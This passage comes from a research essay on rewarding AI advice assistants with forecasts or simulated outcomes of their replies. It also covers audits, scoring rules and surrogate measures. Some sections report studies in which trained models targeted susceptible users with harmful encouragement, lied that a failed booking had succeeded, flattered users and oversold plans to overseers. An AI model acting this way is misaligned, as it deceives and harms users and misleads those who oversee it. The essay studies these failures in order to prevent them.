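Liang and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues are worried about different failures, which is why their advice seems opposite. An invented claim about pet-food subscriptions can deceive someone in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot prevent this kind of deception and give sycophancy as an example. In a blog post on the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that MONA still rewards an agent for overselling its plan to the overseer. RLHS does not address an agent that arranges a good outcome over many steps.

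| Situation | Reward based on a forecast | Reward based on a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One reply contains a false reassurance | The forecaster may believe it | The simulation can expose it |
| A reply conceals something the user never discovers | An informed forecaster can notice | The rater misses it unless the simulation reveals it |
| An agent rigs the result over several steps | The agent gains nothing from the rigged result | The agent gains if the simulation rewards the rigged result |
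| A good plan works for reasons nobody can foresee | The agent is unlikely to learn it | The agent can learn it |

Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss RLHS, would keep using predictions for future systems far more capable than people, and would deal with persuasive single replies by other means, such as better tools for checking an AI's work. They recommended against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because it can reduce performance and developers could still detect most reward hacking. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that judgement may be out of date for agents that work alone on long tasks.

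For an assistant that only gives advice, persuasion is the more immediate danger. Training on forecasts for single replies already resembles MONA, because each reward comes from a prediction about one reply. It therefore gives some protection against multi-step schemes but none against a convincing lie. Showing raters simulated consequences is a sensible addition, as long as the assistant can influence the simulation only through the user's decision. If the assistant can also act, for example by moving money or writing to the user's brother, developers should be much more reluctant to reward it for outcomes.

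A compromise is to show raters immediate outcomes but not later ones. A commenter on the blog post worried that training would produce actions that merely looked good to the judge. One author replied that when an agent operates a computer, the overseer should probably see the immediate result of each action, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. For advice, the equivalent might be to show the forecaster the user's next message, but not how the user felt about the advice six months later.

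### Models that pick out susceptible users

An assistant can earn a high reward by misleading only some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on the reactions of simulated users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. In conversations modelled on therapy, these users liked an assistant that encouraged a habit such as drug use.

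The model learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, even after training in which every user was gameable. The researchers think this is probably because the tests' prompts differ from the conversations in which the model learned to manipulate people.

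The researchers tried to prevent this in two ways. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but not reliably. In one task, the assistant had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Once the filter removed those lies, it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

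The users were artificial, the model is now obsolete, and the researchers designed the tasks to invite manipulation. Even so, the work is the clearest early demonstration that a model can tailor deception to the person who supplies its reward.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these tasks and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward was a language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be, which makes it a forecast label with a very short horizon. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

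In the therapy task, larger models exploited gameable users less (a correlation of −0.84). In the tasks where a general-purpose chatbot gave advice or discussed politics, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). Further tests on the advice task linked the difference to how the task was set up. Larger models were more careful when their instructions cast them as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable. But they were better at noticing when a user's writing style showed a wish for approval, and at exploiting that wish. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable assistant will be safer to train on predicted satisfaction.

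The models could get higher reward without doing harm. In both advice tasks, for instance, asking the user a question also raised predicted satisfaction. Two models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation. Safety training seems to have helped by making harmful replies rare from the start, leaving few for the reward to reinforce.

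The latest work replaces simulated reactions with forecasts learned from real ones. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on conversations from Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. The model makes 39 forecasts of what a user will do, such as agree, gain an insight or come back within a given number of days. The researchers then used the forecasts to choose replies in conversations with simulated users.

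When Zhu and colleagues chose replies only for predicted agreement, predicted return visits rose 95% as much as when they used a balanced mix of 26 forecasts. But when they chose replies for social signals like agreement, users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. The researchers conclude that these users were disclosing less, not feeling better. Choosing replies that would draw long messages made signs of distress 2.4 percentage points more common, and users dwelt on their troubles. The balanced mix left distress about the same and increased positive feelings.

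One training method produced an assistant that mostly repeated a single filler token, yet the model that predicted return visits still gave it a high score. No human forecaster would make that mistake, but an automated one can fail completely on text unlike its training data, and training the assistant tends to produce such text.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes a similar problem with models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. Approval rates also differed between kinds of conversation, so a reward model could score well by identifying the kind of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality. A forecast reward could go wrong in the same way, because the chance that the woman resigns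 depends more on her than on the assistant. Comparing forecasts only between replies to the same prompt removes this problem.

### Making forecasters harder to mislead

The simplest protection is to have someone other than the user make the forecast. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, but Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. However, if annotators predict how pleased a susceptible user will be, an accurate forecast rewards the model for exploiting that user. Asking them instead what the user will wrongly believe, or about harm within six months, reduces that incentive.

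An outsider also needs information that doesn't come from the reply. In the shopping experiment, that would be the product list. For the dog-treat plan, it could be how often similar businesses cover their owner's bills in the first few months. Annotators could use such figures to estimate the chance of poor sales, write the estimate down before opening the replies, and change it only if a reply gives the woman a real way to improve her sales.

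Someone should also check a reply's factual claims before the forecaster reads it. If the checker marks the claim about pet-food subscriptions as unsupported, the annotator can keep her estimate of a 70% chance of poor sales. She may still expect the woman to believe the claim and resign in 70% of cases. That gives a 49% chance that the savings run out, compared with 42% without the claim, so the lie lowers the reply's reward, as it should. The checker should also add important facts that the reply left out, because a reply can mislead without saying anything false, for example by not mentioning a $770 dishwasher.

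When developers simulate outcomes, they should keep the reply out of the part of the simulation that determines the outcome. For the dog-treat question, this takes three separate steps.

- One model plays the woman, reads the reply and decides whether to resign.
- A second model sees her decision, her savings and her plan, but not the reply, and simulates the next six months of sales.
- A rater compares how things turned out after each of the two replies.

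If one model did all of this in a single conversation, it might treat the invented claim as a fact about the market and simulate many new subscribers. Developers should also run the simulation many times for each reply, because a single lucky run would reward bad advice. In RLHS, the rater still takes the conversation into account, so a charming reply can raise the rating even after a bad outcome. Showing raters only the outcomes would avoid this, but they could not then mark down a rude or dishonest reply.

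How much the assistant learns to exploit a forecast also depends on how developers use it. *CharacterFlywheel* uses its predictions of user behaviour only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, not as a direct reward. When Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant directly on the balanced mix of forecasts, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without saying much more, and users agreed with it less, although the reward favoured agreement. Training it instead on pairs of its own replies ranked by the forecasts changed its behaviour less and took about a seventeenth of the computing.

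None of these precautions is certain to work, so developers should measure how easily replies sway their forecasters. They can take a few hundred replies, add a false but comforting claim to a copy of each, and give the originals and the copies to different annotators. If the copies receive better forecasts, the assistant will probably learn to make such claims during training. Developers should also run the test on reward models. They should repeat it after each round of training with claims taken from the assistant's latest replies, because a forecaster who has learned to distrust invented statistics may still believe an invented success story.

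## Checking forecasts against what happened to users

Developers can add false claims to replies to test how easily they sway a forecaster, but to learn whether her ordinary forecasts come true, they have to ask users afterwards. Anderson and colleagues want companies to do this days or weeks after a conversation, with users who have opted in. They propose using the answers for evaluation first, and for training only where someone has validated them.

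### Running an audit

An audit of forecasts about personal advice could work like this.

1. Developers ask some users for permission before giving them any advice.
2. When one of these users asks for advice, the assistant writes two replies. An automatic check removes the user from the audit if either reply would be unsafe to send.
3. A random draw decides which reply the user sees.
4. Within a day, annotators read the prompt and both replies and forecast the effects of each.
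5. After one month and again after six, developers ask the user what happened, in the same words as the forecast question.

Users won't wait for an annotator, so annotators make their forecasts after the reply is sent. This does no harm as long as they can't see which reply the user received or what she wrote next.

The random draw lets developers attribute a later difference to the replies. Without it, if the assistant tended to be candid with people whose plans were weakest, candour would look harmful, because those people would fail more often whatever they read. Comparison groups also keep developers from crediting a reply with changes that would have happened anyway. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Those with a personalised version came to find it more competent and useful, but the ratings rose about as fast among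 people whose chatbot knew nothing about them.

A random draw shows only average effects. Nobody can find out what would have happened to the woman with the dog-treat plan if she had read the other reply. The estimate also includes the effects of everything the reply leads to. For example, if she reads the flattering reply and then asks about money, the assistant may still warn her.

One of the two replies may be worse for the user, so developers should include only pairs in which they would be willing to send either reply. The audit therefore can't test the most reckless advice. A pilot can also reduce the risk. Before the main study for *Tailored to you*, a two-day pilot with 119 people showed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and the researchers changed its instructions.

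### What to ask users later

The most direct question to ask a user is whether she regrets her decision, and the question has to name the decision. In *Tailored to you*, users reported about the same regret with every version of the chatbot, but the question was about sharing information and choices made during the study, so the answers are little evidence of whether anyone regretted following the advice.

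Since regret can also reflect bad luck, developers should ask the woman at the start what she hopes to achieve in six months, and later how far she has got. They should also ask for plain facts, such as whether she has resigned and whether she has any savings left. People's reports can differ from their behavior. Participants in *Tailored to you* said they had confided about equally in every version of the chatbot, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster with the version that remembered earlier conversations.

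Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring broader effects with established questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures satisfaction with life as a whole, while the PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used similar scales for loneliness, mood and well-being in an experiment where regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and tracked compliance. Auditors should at least ask users which other assistants they consulted, because users may have read several chatbots' replies to the same question.

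These scales are too general to detect the effect of one reply. Even *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, found standardised effects of only 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. General scales are better suited to comparing whole assistants over months, and regret and progress to auditing replies.

The timing of a check also affects its result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that tried to form a relationship with the user lifted mood by 2.5 percentage points more than chatbots that avoided one. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and long-term well-being did not improve. Asking the same people again later shows how far their early answers can be trusted. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, asked people whether they intended to follow the advice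 and later followed up with them, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

### Missing answers and privacy

Many users will never answer the follow-up. *Tailored to you* lost 9.75% of its participants between the first session and the fifth, although it paid $20 an hour plus a bonus for finishing and sent reminders. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and only 37.1% returned for the follow-up about a year later. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) kept its weekly surveys short and still got very few answers.

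Suppose 40% of the people who answer regret their decision. If 90% of users answered, the true rate would lie between 36% and 46%, depending on how the missing users felt. If 37% answered, it could be anywhere from 15% to 78%.

Missing answers distort the results most when they depend on which reply the user saw. A woman who has lost her savings may ignore a survey from the company whose chatbot encouraged her. If many people like her don't answer, the flattering replies will look better than they were. *Tailored to you* checked for this and found no significant difference in drop-out between versions. *Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which estimates who was likely to return and adjusts the results, but this relies on assumptions about why people left. It is safer to pay people for answering and to follow up with a random sample of those who don't.

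Developers should also analyze all users in the groups they were randomly assigned to, as *AI for Proactive Mental Health* did regardless of how much people used the app. Dropping users who stopped reading the candid reply halfway would exclude the people it put off.

A follow-up links a private conversation to later events in someone's life. Anderson and colleagues accept that this could encourage surveillance and want companies to collect as little as possible. Developers could ask users for separate permission to show the conversation to annotators, to contact them later and to train on their answers. *Living with AI Companions* asked for consent again at the second survey. The brother of the man with the long message has not agreed to any of this, so developers should ask the man whether the two are speaking and not contact the brother.

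Volunteers may also differ from other users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that short experiments can contain too many highly active users. An audit that recruits people as they chat will have the same problem.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

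Suppose annotators forecast regret for 100 replies that users have read. The outcome for each reply is 1 if the user felt regret and 0 if they didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast chance of regret | Replies | Users who regretted the decision | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 14 |
| 20% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 15 × 0.64 + 35 × 0.04 = 11 |

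The score is 25/100 = 0.25. Since 45 of the 100 users had regrets, forecasting 45% every time would have scored 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which is slightly better, so the annotators look useless on this measure.

The annotators' forecasts may still be useful as a source of reward, because they put the two groups in the right order. If the replies caused the difference in regret, a reward based on these forecasts would push the assistant towards advice that fewer people regret. A constant forecast of 45% would give every reply the same reward, so the assistant would learn nothing from it.

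The annotators are overconfident, which developers can correct by replacing forecasts of 80% with 60% and forecasts of 20% with 30%. The score then falls to (0.24 + 0.21)/2 = 0.225. The replies stay in the same order, so the correction matters mainly when developers weigh regret against pleasure. Without it, regret would count double, because the forecasts differ by 60 percentage points and the real rates by only 30. A rule that allowed at most a 20% chance of regret would also admit replies that 30% of users regret. Developers should work out the correction on half of the data and test it on the other half, because testing it on the same data would make it look more accurate than it is.

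The Brier score is also a sensible basis for bonuses. An annotator who believes the chance is 60% expects a score of 0.24 if she says so and a worse 0.28 if she says 80%. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) calls a rule like this proper, meaning that nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than their true belief. The Brier score limits the penalty for a confident mistake, as *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out, so one bad forecast can't wipe out a year of good ones. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has no such limit.

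Bonuses can still reward dishonest forecasts if the forecasts decide which reply the user gets. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scoring no longer encourages honesty in that case, because only the chosen option's outcome is observed. Suppose an annotator believes that 90% of users would regret the flattering reply and 50% would regret the candid one. If she reports this, the developers send the candid reply and her expected score is 0.25, where lower is better. If she instead claims 95% for the candid reply, they send the flattering one, and her 90% forecast for it has an expected score of 0.09. She therefore gets a better score by steering the user towards the worse reply. Choosing the reply at random removes this incentive, because her forecasts can't affect which one the user sees.

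Annotators may also get a good Brier score by knowing which users are likely to have regrets, without knowing how the replies affect them. Because the replies were drawn at random, developers can test the predicted effects more directly. They can take 400 conversations in which annotators expected the flattering reply to cause about 40 percentage points more regret than the candid one, and compare the users who received each. If 45% have regrets after the flattering reply and 30% after the candid one, the annotators were right about the direction but overestimated the effect. The gap should be smaller in conversations where annotators expected little difference. If it is the same there, the predicted sizes don't help developers identify where the choice of reply matters most.

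### Estimating late effects from early signs

Six months is a long time to wait for each audit. Researchers in other fields often use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a late one. For example, cancer trials can use tumour size as a surrogate for how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a single estimate of the late outcome.

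The method needs older data on people whose early and late outcomes are both known. Suppose records of small businesses give this rule, in percentage points:

chance that savings run out within six months = 10 + 45 × (resigned within a month) − 1.5 × (subscribers after a month)

In a new audit, 60% of the people who read flattering replies resign within a month, and the group averages four subscribers each. Of those who read candid replies, 20% resign, and the average is six subscribers. The rule predicts that savings will run out for 10 + 27 − 6 = 31% of the first group and 10 + 9 − 9 = 10% of the second. The estimated effect of flattering rather than candid replies is therefore an increase of 21 percentage points, and this estimate is available five months before anyone could observe the effect.

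The central assumption, called surrogacy, is

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the reply, Y the late outcome, S the early measures and X the user's circumstances beforehand. The formula means that once you know S and X, also knowing which reply the user read doesn't help you predict Y. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The first is that nothing hidden influences who gets which reply, which assigning replies at random ensures. The second, called comparability, is that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment.

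Surrogacy fails if the reply has an effect that the early measures miss. Flattery might lead the woman to trust the assistant and, in the third month, follow its advice to take out a loan. Surrogacy also fails if something unmeasured influences both early and late outcomes. Persistent people may find more subscribers in the first month and also keep their businesses alive, so the old data would exaggerate the value of an extra subscriber. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can even reverse the answer, with short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls.

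In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases among informative advertisements. Clickbait also attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a rule learned from informative advertisements would overestimate the purchases it produces. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error but may not remove it. Similarly, satisfaction after a chat might predict later benefit for today's assistants but stop predicting it once developers train an assistant to produce satisfaction.

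Researchers tested the index on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of data on its participants. In Riverside, the programme was offered to randomly chosen welfare recipients, and it raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers withheld Riverside's later results and built the index with data from three other places.

| Early data used | Estimate from the index | Estimate if the early effect simply continued |
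|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 18 months | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 3 years | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

The index came close to the nine-year result with 18 months of data, but with three months its estimate was about a sixth of the effect. Comparability failed a statistical test even at 18 months, although the discrepancy was small, so the method can tolerate some error in its assumptions. But developers couldn't have known in advance that 18 months was enough. Athey and colleagues prove that when one dataset lacks the late outcomes and the other lacks the treatment, no test can show whether the assumptions hold. Without assuming surrogacy, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain.

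Businesses have had encouraging results over shorter periods. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared an index based on 14 days of data with the effects measured after 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65–79% of the changes that the later data would have led Netflix to launch. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a customer-targeting rule trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Estimates from an index of early measures soon matched the effect on revenue over 18 months.

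Developers would probably need a separate index for each kind of decision users ask advice about, since what predicts a failed business won't predict a lasting quarrel. They would also have to keep following some users for the full six months to check whether the index still worked.

### The record of recommender systems

Social media and video platforms have spent years looking for better measures than immediate reactions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what staff at seven platforms had learned. YouTube, for example, stopped ranking videos by clicks alone in 2012 and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back.

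Watch time doesn't show whether people were glad they watched, so platforms began asking users questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" They could survey only a small fraction of views, so they trained models to predict the other answers. At one platform, these predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. By the formula used earlier for human forecasters, a model with that correlation orders about 56% of pairs correctly.

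Surveys can reach people whom click data misses. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* notes that many newsletter readers read the headlines and never click. A user who takes good advice and doesn't return also leaves little trace. But survey answers depend on wording. Platform staff often got significantly different answers when they asked people whether a post made them angry and whether it would make others angry. An audit will have the same problem if its follow-up question doesn't match the forecast.

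Platforms also judge changes by retention, the share of users who come back. Over long periods, this has revealed some harm that was not visible in early activity. Facebook removed several quality filters, including its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but rose above the comparison group's within three months.

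Such reversals seem to be uncommon. The 26 experts from platforms and universities who met for Sigerson and colleagues' paper largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction, and that a measure's early value is often hard to improve on as a predictor of its later value. This is evidence against assuming that immediate ratings are always misleading. However, the exceptions the experts listed include changes to content quality, which are the closest parallel to making an assistant less flattering.

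Retention is a poor guide to benefit because people may return out of habit or for lack of alternatives, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out. Platforms have had little success measuring well-being instead. In the experiments Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, changes to ranking typically moved broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change and found no difference. Narrower questions worked better. For example, hiding like counts on Instagram cut reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2%, but did not change general well-being.

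Surrogates are also subject to Goodhart's law, so they can stop predicting outcomes once teams optimize for them. One expert gave Sigerson and colleagues a hypothetical example in which activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If a team sent everyone a notification every seven days, the prediction would stop working. Han and colleagues chose heart emojis as a reward for Meta's chatbot partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The researchers controlled for how much people had used the chatbot that day, but enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and return more often, so the association doesn't show that earning extra hearts would bring anyone back.

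### A trial to compare the labels

An audit shows how well annotators forecast the effects of existing replies. It doesn't show whether training on their forecasts produces a better assistant, because training changes the replies. A fair trial of that would change only what annotators are asked.

With users' consent, developers would collect several thousand requests for personal advice and have one model write two replies to each. They would randomly assign annotators from a single pool to give either quality labels or forecasts. Both groups should see the same facts about the user and the same notes from fact-checkers, or the trial would partly measure the value of any extra information one group had. Each group would get the same budget, not the same number of labels. If a quality label costs $1 and a forecast costs $2.50, $50,000 buys 50,000 quality labels or 20,000 forecasts.

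A third group of raters should answer specific quality questions, such as whether the reply is accurate, whether its advice is practical and whether it considers the other people involved. Some evidence on flattery suggests that these questions could provide part of the benefit of rating by predicted effects, without asking raters to predict anything.

Developers then train one reward model for each type of label, using the same starting network and settings. Before seeing any outcomes, they must fix the weights used to combine the forecasts. They use each reward model to train a separate copy of the assistant. A reward with larger numbers changes the assistant more, so developers should compare copies that have moved equally far from the original assistant. They should also repeat the training a few times, since two runs on identical labels can produce somewhat different assistants.

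Finally, users are randomly assigned to the assistants for several weeks, and neither the users nor the people who survey them know which assistant each user has. Users rate the advice immediately, then report on regret and progress after one month and again after six months. The developers name one main outcome in advance, such as regret over the decisions users sought advice about.

The trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in regret from 30% to 25%, it needs about 1,250 answers per group, which means recruiting about 3,400 people per group if only 37% respond. *Tailored to you* aimed for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations on its scales. Detecting an effect of 0.05, a sixth of that size, would take 36 times as many people, or about 13,700 per group, so general well-being is a poor choice for the main outcome.

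| Result after six months | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Users of the forecast-trained assistant have fewer regrets and make more progress, even if they liked its advice less at first | Forecast labels |
| They do no better, and the trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile gain | Quality labels, which are easier to collect |
| Specific quality questions do as well as forecasts | The specific questions |
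| Predicted outcomes improve during training but real ones don't | Quality labels, unless developers can make the forecasters harder to mislead |
| Forecasts help with careers and relationships but not with shopping | Forecast labels for careers and relationships only |

Large companies already have most of what they need for such a trial. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of Meta's chatbot and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The companies would mainly need to follow users for months, which Denton and colleagues describe as hard to do at scale. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking whether early measures can be trusted.

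A company could first add quality labels to the audit, which requires no new training. If those labels identify the reply users regret less as reliably as the more expensive forecasts do, the company has little reason to pay for the full trial.
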